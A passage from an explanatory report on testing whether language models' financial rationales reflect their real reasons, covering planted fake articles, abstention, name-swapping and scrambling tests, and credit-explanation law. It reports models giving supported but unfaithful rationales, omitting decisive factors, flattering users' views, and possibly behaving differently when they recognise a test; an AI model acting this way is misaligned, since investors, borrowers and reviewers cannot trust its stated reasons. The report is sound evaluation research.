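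One of the larger systems in the study had ten agents and a supervisor, which read their forecasts and ran further searches. In 29% of runs with the invented article, the supervisor wrote in its rationale that only one report supported the event or that it was missing from other coverage. The system used the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor was highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs, so any doubts it expressed in the other runs did not affect the result.

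These results show that a rationale can be plausible, supported and faithful but still untrustworthy, because it rests on an event that never happened. The invented article changed most of the opposing forecasts, and the rationales were faithful in naming it as the reason. They were also supported in the narrow sense that the cited article did report the event, so a reviewer who checked each claim against its document would find nothing wrong.

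Some of these rationales may not have been faithful, though. The 95% includes cases in which the original forecast already agreed with the article. Many of those forecasts would have pointed the same way without the article, so the event may not have been the real reason for their direction.

Average accuracy did not reveal the problem either. The forecasts had the right direction 48% of the time without the invented article and 52% with it, a difference that could be chance. But accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% when it happened to point the right way, so the forecasts were about as accurate overall as the invented articles.

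### Two articles that disagree

On 41 of the stock questions, Zhang and Stadie also gave models two invented articles that pointed in opposite directions. They counted a forecast as "no call" if the predicted move was too small for an investor to act on.

| News in the prompt | Forecasts too small to act on |
|---|---|
| Ordinary news | 68% |
| With one invented article | 30% |
| With two conflicting invented articles | 31% |

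The first row shows the models responding appropriately to weak evidence, mostly forecasting small moves when the news gave little reason to expect a large one. When the prompt included the two contradictory articles, the typical forecast was instead 1.9 times as large as with ordinary news, and its direction depended on which article the model followed.

The models' rationales mentioned the contradiction in 83% of cases, but none of the 614 rationales expressed uncertainty about the direction of the move. A reader who saw the contradiction mentioned might assume that the forecast allowed for it.

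The format may have contributed to this, because the models had to give a single expected return. They could not forecast a large move in an unknown direction, which might have been a sensible reading of two dramatic but contradictory reports. They could still have given a number near zero or written that the direction was unclear.

### Signals that identify weaker forecasts

A system can measure how strong the evidence is without relying on the model's stated confidence. In *Can News Predict the Market?*, Karaoglu and Gowda (2026) built one that labels each news article about a company as bullish, bearish or neutral, gives more weight to recent and widely reported stories, and predicts whether the share price will rise, fall or stay roughly flat. It also warns when, for example, the two leading labels have similar scores, the news has gaps, or removing a few articles would change the prediction.

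Forecasts with at most one flag received a high rating, those with two a medium rating, and those with three or more a low one. On 192 forecasts for eight companies not used to tune the system, accuracy was 49.4% for high ratings, 28.9% for medium and 26.3% for low. The gap between high and medium would be unlikely to be chance if the forecasts were independent, but they overlap, since each company contributed 24.

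The high-rated forecasts were still barely better than answering "flat" every time, which would have been right 48.4% of the time. Part of the gap may also come from the kind of forecast rather than the quality of its evidence. The published scores imply that "flat" forecasts were right about 53% of the time, and forecasts of a rise or fall about 24%. If the high ratings went mostly to "flat" forecasts, the ratings would look informative for that reason alone. Comparing the ratings separately for each kind of forecast would show how much this matters.

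The useful signals also came from measurements rather than from reading the rationale. The ratings were based on measurements such as how many articles the system had to remove before the forecast changed. In 20 of the 192 cases, removing one article was enough. This resembles a controlled change to the evidence, and a reader could not learn the result from fluent prose alone. A language model wrote a summary of each forecast afterwards, using the system's own record of the evidence. In repeated runs on 30 cases, these summaries were stable and passed an automatic check for invented content.

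### The cost of declining to forecast

A system that can identify its weaker forecasts can withhold them, but it will also withhold some correct ones. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested a simple version of this on its factual questions by having each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The table's figures are shares of all questions, and the rates of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

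| Model | Correct, normal answers | Wrong, normal answers | Correct, with abstention | Wrong, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

GPT-5's rate of correct answers fell by 7 percentage points, while its rate of wrong answers fell by 30. Most users would accept that trade, but it would lower GPT-5's rank on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

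The trade-off between accuracy and coverage is harder in markets. In *Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance*, Isufaj, Mollá and Prendinger (2025) used one model to forecast the price of a fund that tracks the American market and a second to reject unreliable forecasts. With the second model, predicted rises were correct 70% of the time, up from 55%, but the system predicted only 7% of actual rises, down from 52%. Predicted falls were correct 83% of the time, up from 32%, but the system acted on only 2% of forecasts, which may be too few to show that the improvement will last.

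Checking whether a model's answers agree worked on factual questions but may also fail for shares. The small models that Singh and Rezaeimanesh tested almost always repeated the same answer, although they were right only about half the time. The researchers also tried acting only on forecasts above a confidence cut-off chosen using 2021 data. None of the 18 combinations of model, input and confidence measure gave a reliable improvement in 2022 and 2023.

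In *FinAbstain*, Torres, Cheng and Huang (2026) propose a system that would treat contradictory evidence as a reason for caution. It would combine disagreement between agents, conflicts between sources and other signs of uncertainty into one score. If the score were too high, the system could decline to forecast, look for more evidence, reduce the size of the trade or refer the case to a person. This design addresses the failure with the two conflicting articles, but nobody has shown that it works. All the results are simulated, as Torres and colleagues state repeatedly. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* nevertheless reports that abstention in FinAbstain "raised accuracy", a claim that its cited source does not support.

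The right level of caution also depends on the decision. A forecaster who is right 53% of the time can make money over many trades if gains and losses are equal in size and costs are low, but a rule requiring 75% confidence would exclude all of those trades. If the model declines to answer, an investor who already owns the retailer's shares still has to decide whether to hold them, and holding them carries risk.

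## Which tests expose an unsupported rationale, and what does each miss?

A bank that files a model's rationale as the record of a trade needs some way to test it. To guard against narrative bias, Kong and colleagues set five requirements for testing rationales:

- Trace each key claim to a specific passage or data field that existed on the forecast date, and store the link.
- Audit the claims for invented events, wrong quantities and information from after that date.
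- Report how often claims fail the audit, alongside the system's performance, rather than a few chosen examples.
- Replace the company's name, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and check that facts about one company do not carry over to the other.
- Feed in scrambled or irrelevant inputs, which should not produce a detailed causal story or a confident trade.

They treat these as pass or fail. A backtest that fails any of them can count as a stress test or a proof of concept, but not as evidence that the system would make money in use. A strict pass mark is hard to apply because hardly any system will have a failure rate of zero. Even Guo and colleagues' full correction system left at least 3.6% of claims unsupported, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. Applying one would also require people to run the checks consistently, but of the 50 people who completed Kong and colleagues' survey,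 five always ran technical checks for the biases and 21 rarely or never did.

Existing measures cover some of the list. Citation precision and recall can serve as failure rates, the leaked share covers dates, and the membership, direction and coverage checks do a similar job for credit explanations. But the list leaves out two useful tests. One is to search for evidence that the rationale omitted, even though Kong and colleagues' own example of narrative bias is an earnings summary that omits warning signs. The other is to change the cited evidence, as TimeLitmus does, and see whether the forecast changes accordingly.

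### Swapping the company's name

To run the name test on the retailer, a reviewer replaces its name with a code such as "Company A", or with the name of another real retailer. The reviewer must also replace everything else that identifies the company, including its ticker, brands, executives and loyalty scheme. The reviewer then gives the model each version many times, in a new conversation each time, compares how often it returns "buy", and searches the rationales for facts that are not in the report. If "a trusted household brand" appears only with the real name, the phrase probably came from training. If the new name belongs to a discount chain and the rationale starts to praise low prices, that fact came from the name too.

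Researchers have removed names from financial text since at least 2023, when *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* replaced company names in news headlines with "Blahblahblah". In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) had Claude pick the 20 most attractive value investments from about 500 large American companies, using only a table of financial measures. One version of the table identified companies by ticker and the other by code. Cuccarese also rescaled the measures within each sector, because size and sector can reveal a famous company. Across five repetitions, an average of 7 of the 20 picks differed between the versions.

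Cuccarese attributes the difference to brand recognition. But some of it must be ordinary variation, and the paper does not report how many picks differ when the same version is run twice. Two health insurers moved up in four of the five repetitions when Claude could see their tickers, which is the strongest sign of a consistent effect. If each move were a coin toss, a given company would move up in at least four of five repetitions 19% of the time, so two cases among hundreds of companies are weak evidence.

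The same paper's work on cancer drugs gives the clearest example of memory entering a rationale. When Claude could see gene names, it ranked KRAS first and cited existing drugs against it, which were not in the data. When codes replaced the names, it ranked the same gene fifth and cited only the measurements.

Name swapping can also change how many shares an agent holds. Wang compared 43 pairs of trading runs that differed only in whether the agents saw real names and dates. When they did, the portfolio moved more with the market in 38 pairs, and returns were 1.3 percentage points higher on average. The agents mostly held more shares and did not pick better ones, so a reviewer who compared only the picks could have missed the effect.

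### Scrambled and irrelevant inputs

In this test, the reviewer destroys the information in the retailer's report, runs the model on what is left, and counts how often it still returns a confident recommendation with a detailed rationale. A good response would be that the report makes no sense.

The value of a scrambling test depends heavily on how the text is scrambled. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) points out that shuffling whole sentences preserves every fact within them. "Revenue rose 4%" means the same at the end of the report as at the beginning, so a model that still explains the quarter has done nothing wrong. Moving the numbers between lines works better, because the 22% might then appear as the number of new shops. The reviewer can also substitute an irrelevant document, but has to confirm that it is irrelevant, because a rival's report on the same quarter might contain real information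 about the retailer's market.

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, ran a scrambled-input test on market data. Aggarwal asked twelve models whether the price of an asset such as Bitcoin would be higher at a later date. They could give a forecast, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody can know. The scrambled inputs showed the asset's own figures from a different date.

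| Market data in the prompt | Models gave a forecast |
|---|---|
| Short panel, real figures | 24.5% |
| Full panel, real figures | 37.6% |
| Full panel, technical indicators from another date | 38.3% |
| Full panel, all figures from another date | 36.8% |

One model that received wrong indicators cited them as proof that Bitcoin was "in a confirmed downtrend." Aggarwal concludes that models make the forecasts because the panel of indicators looks professional, whatever information it contains.

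The table supports a narrower conclusion. Aggarwal made the false figures consistent with one another, so even a model that processed every number carefully could not have told the false panels from the real ones. The error was making a forecast at all, since the real figures could not predict the price either.

In a separate set of 40 cases, the full panel visibly belonged to a different asset. The models gave a forecast 3.5% of the time in these cases, compared with 54.0% with the correct panel. A model can pass this test by spotting the mismatch, so passing reveals little about how it treats real but weak evidence. Subtler scrambling doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the model no reason to refuse.

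### Why a change test needs unchanged re-runs

After a bad headline, Wang's agents sold 31.4% of the affected shares they held, compared with 20.3% of their other holdings. In runs where Wang hid the headlines, the agents still sold 31.2% of the shares with bad news, apparently in response to prices. Without those runs, a reviewer would have accepted a rationale citing the headline.

Chance and trivial edits also change answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that removing a comma can change a model's answer, yet faithfulness tests rarely measure this sensitivity separately.

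Suppose a reviewer reverses the revenue figures in 100 company reports, and the model's recommendation flips in 30 of them. For another 100 reports, the reviewer runs the model twice without changing anything, and the recommendation flips in 18. The evidence can then account for only the difference:

difference = 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12

standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 100) ≈ 0.06

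95% interval = 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.06 ≈ 0 to 0.24

Reversing the revenue may therefore have changed anywhere from almost none of the recommendations to nearly a quarter of them. If the true difference is 12 points, a test of this size will detect it only about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the reviewer would need roughly 200 reports in each group. Using the same reports for both comparisons usually makes the difference easier to detect, because borderline recommendations tend to change in both.

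Re-runs account for randomness but not for the effect of editing the text. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) studied two tasks at the bank BNY, including rating the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. When they replaced a risky passage with another that expressed the same kind of risk, the rating still changed about 31% of the time, where even a one-point change counted. A second baseline with harmless edits, such as rewording the revenue sentence without changing the figure, would show how often editing alone changes the output.

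### Testing the retailer's rationale

The table applies five tests to the four defects in the retailer example. The last column covers the case where the model still returns "buy" after someone reverses the figures it cited.

| Test | Revenue misquoted as 14% | Loyalty scheme "lifted" revenue | Inventories left out | "Buy" whatever the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source checking | Yes | Yes, if the checker treats the cause as a separate claim | No | No |
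| Omission checking | No | No | Yes | No |
| Controlled changes | No | No | Partly | Yes, with enough runs |
| Name swapping | Only if the figure came from memory | Only if the claim came from memory | No | Only if the name produced the answer |
| Scrambled inputs | No | Partly | No | Sometimes |

A controlled change to inventories can show whether the missing inventory figure affected the answer, but only if the reviewer already knows it is missing. Scrambled inputs can show that a model tends to invent causes, but not whether a particular cause is false. They can also catch a model that recommends every company, unless it detects the scrambled inputs and declines those while still recommending every ordinary company.

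The tests are more useful together. If the model still answers "buy" when the figures are reversed but rarely does when a code replaces the retailer's name, the name probably led to that answer. If it still answers "buy" in both tests, it may favour most companies.

A reviewer can measure what a test misses by planting faults. Wang did this with a test for leaks of future data into an agent's prompts. The test replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, then checks that the agent's earlier prompts stay the same. Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of 12 recorded runs. The original test caught 36 of the 48 leaks because it often used days when the agents did not trade. After Wang switched it to days when they did, it caught all 48. A bank could do the same by inserting wrong figures and false causes into sound rationales and counting how many its checkers find.

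### Sufficiency tests

Most change tests measure whether evidence is necessary, meaning that the answer changes without it. A sufficiency test measures whether the cited evidence is enough to produce the answer by itself. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the standard definition:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x_R)

where s(x) is the score the model gives its original answer after reading the whole input, and s(x_R) is the score after reading only the words in the rationale. Lower is better. If the model gives "buy" a probability of 80% from the full report and 75% from the quoted passages alone, the result is 0.05.

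Pawar and colleagues ran both kinds of test on financial advice. Eight models matched each of 100 invented clients with one of 13 advisers and named the three client details they said mattered most. To test necessity, the researchers changed one of the 18 details and counted how often the choice of adviser changed. To test sufficiency, they kept one detail, hid the other 17, and counted how often the choice stayed the same. In about 58% of responses on each test, at least one detail the model had not named scored higher than the lowest-scoring detail it had named.

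That figure probably overstates the problem. Each score came from only three runs, and the comparison used the highest-scoring of 15 unnamed details, so one of them would often come out ahead by chance. The trend with reasoning is harder to dismiss. For GPT-5.4, the rate on the sufficiency test fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting.

A free-text rationale is harder to test because its sentences are not in the report, so researchers cannot keep or hide them. Some researchers put the rationale into the prompt and check whether the model gives the same answer. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) warns that the result is hard to interpret, and repeats an earlier argument that such tests measure only whether a model is consistent with itself. For example, "Strong demand makes the shares attractive" would lead almost any model to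 answer "buy", because the sentence already contains the conclusion.

A false rationale can also be sufficient. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about descriptions of a model's internal state, which can contain a false claim and still have enough information to reconstruct that state. Similarly, the claim that the loyalty scheme lifted revenue might be enough to reproduce "buy". A check in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) is weaker still. It derives five questions from an explanation and tests whether they can be answered from that explanation, a test that an invented story should pass easily.

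Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, raise a more basic objection. They prove that if a model's answer can vary among inputs that fit the same explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another. For example, nearly every report that fits the explanation "revenue rose 4% and guidance is unchanged" might lead to "buy" among healthy retailers, while many might not among retailers with unsold stock. A sufficiency score therefore means little unless the tester specifies the population of reports.

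One test has the model write alternative inputs that fit its explanation, answer the original question for each, and compare those answers with the first one. By this measure, explanations were generally insufficient, and larger or more accurate models did little better. The test shows only whether an explanation is sufficient for the kinds of inputs the model expects. If the model expects every retailer with rising revenue to have well-managed inventory, a rationale that cites only a retailer's rising revenue will pass.

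### Objections to the tests

Edited inputs may be unrealistic. A report in which revenue falls but management raises its guidance is unusual, and a client profile with 17 of 18 details hidden is even more so. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) criticises earlier methods of finding sufficient evidence because they rely heavily on inputs unlike the data a model normally receives. A model's behaviour on such inputs may not carry over to ordinary reports. Comparing two real quarters avoids this problem, but many things differ between them.

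Name swapping removes legitimate knowledge along with prejudice. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example that laying off 10,000 people is ominous for a struggling retailer but may signal discipline at a profitable technology company. They had GPT-4o-mini estimate the risk of a credit downgrade from earnings calls held after its training data ended, so it could not have memorized the outcomes. Its estimates were more accurate with the original transcripts than with anonymized ones. About 41% of the loss came from the model losing evidence or using different passages, and about 59% from it judging the same passages differently.

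Wu and colleagues masked names, numbers and places, and recovered much of the original signal when they kept the numbers. Replacing only the name should therefore lose less of it. A recommendation that changes with the name shows only that the name mattered, and a sensible analyst would also use what they know about a company. Masking can also create a preference. In *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026), two models that had hardly any preference between "buy" and "sell" began to lean towards "buy" when the researchers removed company names and tickers.

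Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. The 3.5% rate on mismatched panels may be an example. In Aggarwal's pilot runs, either a reminder that 50 means a coin flip or an explicit "unknowable" option was enough to suppress the unjustified forecasts. A bank that includes such a hint in its test prompt will get better results than its traders get without it.

A good average is weak evidence about any single model or decision. Aggarwal's average combines three groups of models that behaved very differently. Four models never gave a forecast with any of the panels, three nearly always did, and the three Claude models' rate rose from 1.4% with the short panel to 40.3% with the full one. To find out whether revenue affected a particular "buy", a reviewer has to run that report many times, with and without the change to revenue.

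### The cost in model calls

The table gives the estimated cost of testing one rationale for the retailer. The numbers of runs are illustrative, except in the row based on Pawar and colleagues' design.

| Test | Model calls needed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Source checking | One to split the rationale, one for each of four claims | 5 |
| Omission checking | One to list contrary evidence, one to look for it in the rationale | 2 |
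| Scrambled inputs | 20 scrambled reports | 20 |
| Sufficiency with model-written alternatives | 20 to write reports, 20 to answer | 40 |
| Necessity and sufficiency of 18 details | Three runs for each detail on each test | 108 |
| Controlled change to revenue | 100 edited runs, 100 unchanged | 200 |
| Name swapping | 100 renamed runs, 100 unchanged | 200 |

The last two tests can share their unchanged runs, which saves 100 calls. Cutting the number of runs also saves calls but weakens the result. Even if none of the 20 scrambled reports produces a story, the true rate of such stories could be as high as 14%. At 108 calls per client, Pawar and colleagues' design needs 86,400 calls for 100 clients and eight models. Attribution methods such as SHAP also require a lot of computation, and Admoni, Amir and colleagues report in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* that this has limited large-scale comparisons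 of answers with explanations.

A bank that produces thousands of rationales a day could check the sources and omissions in all of them. But it could probably only afford to use the tests with hundreds of runs on a sample, or on decisions large enough to justify the expense.

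## When does it matter that a sound reason was not the real one?

Suppose a rationale for buying the retailer's shares passes every source check and makes a reasonable case, but the model would have returned "buy" whatever the report contained. A bank can discover this if it runs enough tests. It then has to decide whether the rationale is still useful, which depends on how readers use it.

### Explaining a decision and helping a reader

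Wenshuo Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a language model can predict what someone will choose, or write a coherent reason for the choice, without explaining it. A reason counts as an explanation only if there is evidence that it tracks what produced or shaped the choice. Without that evidence, a model that predicts well and gives a persuasive reason deserves credit for both, and perhaps for suggesting a cause worth testing, but not for explaining the decision.

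Suppose somebody turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, and a model explains that losses weigh more heavily on them than gains. A general dislike of risk would lead to the same refusal. Wang suggests separating these causes by changing the reference point. For example, a researcher could offer the same person a choice between $100 for certain and an even chance of $210 or nothing. The risk is the same, but no outcome is a loss. If the person now takes the gamble, sensitivity to losses becomes the better explanation. Wang would still apply that conclusion only to the kind of gamble and the people tested.

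A model's account of its own "buy" is a different case, since text can accurately describe a model's calculations and still be wrong about a person's. But the same standard applies. A rationale explains the recommendation only if there is evidence to distinguish it from an explanation the model could have given for any "buy". Controlled changes to the report can provide that evidence.

The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* recommends judging explanations partly by their "actionability", meaning how much they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. On this view, people should treat a model's rationale as an argument to evaluate critically, one that is valuable because it brings out assumptions, uncertainties and alternatives.

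The paper expressly denies that usefulness can replace faithfulness and warns that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That is hard to reconcile with treating a rationale as only an argument. If it is only an argument, its origin should not matter, just as a judge can weigh a lawyer's argument without knowing whether the lawyer believes it. The paper does not say which uses need a faithful explanation and which need only a good argument, and it reports no experiments of its own.

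Wang accepts that a rationale can be useful to its users without identifying a cause, as long as nobody presents it as a scientific explanation. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the two titles suggest.

### An analyst who checks every claim

An analyst who confirms the retailer's figures, redoes the arithmetic and looks for contrary evidence does not need to know why the model returned "buy". If the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them, the case for buying is as good as if a colleague had written it. The analyst can treat the rationale as an argument, and Wang's objection has little force here, because the analyst is explaining the retailer's prospects, not the model's behaviour.

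An analyst can be misled by treating the existence of a good case as evidence in itself. Suppose half the shares in a group are worth buying, and a model can write an accurate case for buying 90% of those and 80% of the rest. Learning that such a case exists raises the chance that a share is worth buying only from 50% to 53% (0.45 divided by 0.85). The analyst has to weigh the contents of that case and of a case against buying.

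*From Plausible to Actionable* proposes having models argue for different views while a person makes the decision. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis without choosing one. For the retailer, the analyst could ask for a case for buying and a case for selling, and the case for selling would probably include the 22% rise in inventories. Because the model would make no recommendation, nobody would need to ask what its real reason was, although a model that favours well-known companies might still argue one side better.

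The real basis matters again if the analyst treats the model's "buy" as a second opinion. An analyst who has checked the argument might feel more confident because the model reached the same conclusion. But if the retailer's name produced the recommendation, the agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the figures the analyst has already checked.

It also matters when a bank investigates a loss. Suppose the model's rationale cited unchanged guidance, and the shares fell after management cut its forecast. A risk team that believed the rationale might change how the model reads guidance. If the model had never used the guidance, that change would not fix the fault, and the next recommendation would have it too.

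### An investor who relies on the text

It matters when an investor relies on the stated reason to predict when the model will change its recommendation. Suppose the model recommends the retailer because management kept its guidance, and the investor decides to sell if management ever cuts it. That plan can work even if the guidance had no part in the recommendation. But if the investor instead expects the model to withdraw its "buy" after a cut, the plan depends on the model having used the guidance. If it didn't, the model may still recommend the stock after the cut.

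Experiments can partly show whether explanations help such investors. *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 184 people who had little or no trading experience. It came before most research on language models as financial advisers. Each participant made four decisions about buying or selling a share and earned a 50 pence bonus for each correct one. The researchers removed decisions with failed attention checks, leaving 734.

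The participants saw a price chart with technical indicators, and a prediction of whether the price would be higher a week later. The prediction came from a random forest, a conventional model that combines many simple decision trees, and was shown with a confidence score. Each participant made one decision without an explanation and one with each of three kinds:

- a table of three similar days from the past
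- a table of the indicators, coloured by their SHAP values
- a rule that compared the indicators with thresholds

Cau and colleagues chose the cases so that half the low-confidence predictions and half the high-confidence ones were wrong, although the stated confidence of the latter was 75% to 90%. Someone who always followed the advice would have done no better than chance, so the experiment tests whether people can tell good advice from bad.

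The table shows how often participants followed the prediction. The published regression implies these rates, and they match the four that the researchers report directly.

| Explanation | Low confidence, prediction right | Low confidence, prediction wrong | High confidence, prediction right | High confidence, prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 37% | 39% | 63% |
| Similar past days | 46% | 48% | 39% | 53% |
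| SHAP table | 33% | 52% | 46% | 41% |
| Rule | 39% | 55% | 55% | 54% |

Cau and colleagues conclude that SHAP tables and rules can produce appropriate trust when the model is confident. In those cases, participants made the correct decision 52.5% of the time with the SHAP table and 50.5% with the rule, compared with 43.0% with similar past days. But participants who saw the rule followed confident wrong predictions almost exactly as often as confident right ones. The explanations look helpful mainly because people without one followed 63% of the confident wrong predictions but only 39% of the confident right ones.

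At low confidence the pattern reversed, and people did best with no explanation. With every cell in the table weighted equally, participants made the correct decision 46% to 47% of the time under each of the four conditions. So the explanations changed which advice people followed without improving their decisions overall. The individual figures are uncertain because each cell has only about 46 decisions, and two cells have to differ by roughly 20 percentage points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

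The participants did not think the explanations had influenced them much. When they ranked what had helped them decide, they put the explanation below both the chart and the prediction. But they may have been wrong about their own reasons, like the shoppers choosing stockings.

The experiment also included an explanation that was not the real one. A separate program, not the random forest, chose the similar past days, while the SHAP tables and rules described the forest itself. The explanations drawn from the forest led to better decisions when it was confident and worse ones when it was not. This does not clearly show that faithful explanations are better, and the three formats also differed in how much work they required from the reader.

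None of these explanations was a fluent paragraph, so the results may not carry over to a language model's rationale. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites two 2026 studies of prose explanations, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, which found that people often consider a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong. It also cites work by Ajwani and colleagues, who call this "adversarial helpfulness" because the explanation makes a wrong answer look right. These studies concern explanations in general, not investment advice.

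The paper suggests two reasons the effect might be strong. Models tend to agree with their users, so their explanations may repeat what a reader already believes. An investor who mentions liking the retailer may receive a rationale that praises it. A reader's expertise matters too, since technical vocabulary may impress a layperson who misses a flaw in the reasoning that a specialist would notice. Kim and colleagues' readers, for example, seemed to prefer comparisons with past periods but had no way to test them.

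This evidence gives little reason to think investors can detect unsupported reasons from the text alone. It does not measure detection directly, because Cau and colleagues planted no false claims in their explanations, and a participant could reject a sound explanation and still profit. The close agreement between annotators of clinical claims suggests that people probably do better with the source in front of them. An investor is therefore more likely to spot the unsupported claim about the loyalty scheme if the relevant passage of the report appears beside it.

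### A lender who must give reasons

A borrower who is refused a loan may spend money acting on the lender's explanation. Suppose a bank refuses the retailer a loan because of its debt, but a language model writes that the problem was high inventories. Inventories did rise by 22%, so the reason is supported and sounds sensible. The retailer sells its surplus stock at a loss, applies again and is refused again. The explanation is useful here only if it is faithful. Wang's position and the one in *From Plausible to Actionable* both lead to this conclusion.

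American law does too. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, sets out what a lender must tell a refused applicant. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify a consumer of its decision. A refusal must include either the specific reasons or notice of the right to request them within 60 days.

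The lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. It cannot just write that the applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach the required credit score. The rules for businesses depend on their size. If the retailer's annual revenue is above $1 million, the lender has to give written reasons only when the retailer requests them in writing within 60 days.

The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, effectively makes faithfulness a legal requirement. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may list only factors in that system, and must include every one that was a principal reason for the refusal. In the audited loan case, Phi-2's explanation would not have complied, because it omitted the loan amount.

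A reason's plausibility doesn't matter under this standard. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. A language model could do harm here because models sometimes replace odd contributing factors with more believable ones.

In another respect, the rule requires less than a typical rationale contains, because the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, and the interpretation suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A short list taken directly from the scoring system can therefore comply, while a fluent paragraph gives a model more opportunities to add something false.

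The law also allows more than one way to identify the principal reasons. Under the interpretation, a lender can identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. The lender can also use other methods that give substantially similar results.

Suppose the retailer scores 10 points for inventories and 20 for debt. If applicants who just passed averaged 22 and 24, the retailer's larger shortfall against them is in inventories (12 points, versus 4 for debt). If all applicants averaged 18 and 30, its larger shortfall against that group is in debt (10 points, versus 8 for inventories). A lender could avoid the difficulty by listing both factors, but with a dozen factors the two methods might produce different lists. SHAP, which the interpretation does not name, also depends on the comparison group.

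These methods suit a system that awards separate points for each factor. When a language model makes the credit decision, there are no such points to compare. The interpretation also covers decisions by human judgment, where the reasons must be factors that the person deciding actually reviewed. A language model doesn't fit neatly into either category, but in both the lender must give the reasons it actually used. The model's own explanation for refusing a loan is poor evidence of those reasons, because stated reasons often omit factors that changed the answer.

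### The American rules in December 2026

The CFPB stated in a circular about its sample refusal forms that lenders using AI could not rely on the forms' checklist of reasons if the reasons were not specific and accurate. An earlier circular dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025.

The duty still applies after the withdrawal, because the regulation and its official interpretation, which contains the accuracy requirement, did not change. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law group, explains that the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents at once because it had adopted a policy against such guidance, and that it did not criticise any particular interpretation. The practical change may be in enforcement, which the agency said it was reducing.

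A similar warning about checklists remains outside the withdrawn circulars, in the notes to the sample forms in the Federal Reserve's parallel version of the regulation. In a copy published by CustomsMobile, the notes state that ticking the closest reason on the list is not enough if the lender actually used a different factor. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". An applicant given the second reason might get a reference from a finance company, which the lender would ignore.

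Two rules from 2026 changed other parts of Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the April rule, which took effect on July 21, 2026, removed liability for policies that have unequal effects without discriminatory intent, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. A May rule removed reasons for refusal from the data collected about small-business lending, but it did not change the notice to the applicant. A lender in December 2026 therefore still has to give the principal reasons it actually used.

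### The European right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system, if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, but not of companies such as the retailer.

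The American duty applies however the lender reached its decision, and the lender can disclose the principal factors without saying whether a computer was involved. The European right applies only where an AI system was involved, but it covers what the system did. A bank might have to explain whether a low score led to an automatic refusal or only prompted an employee to look more closely. Article 86 has no equivalent of the American wording about factors "actually considered or scored", but it does require an explanation of the decision's main elements, and a reason that played no part in the decision could hardly be one of them.

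A European amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. It delayed the start of the rules for the group of high-risk systems that includes credit scoring from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

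Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main obligations for high-risk systems, so the delay may not cover the right to an explanation. But that right applies only if a system counts as high-risk, and according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the provisions that define the legal framework for such systems are postponed. So a person refused credit in December 2026 can't safely rely on Article 86 to get an explanation.
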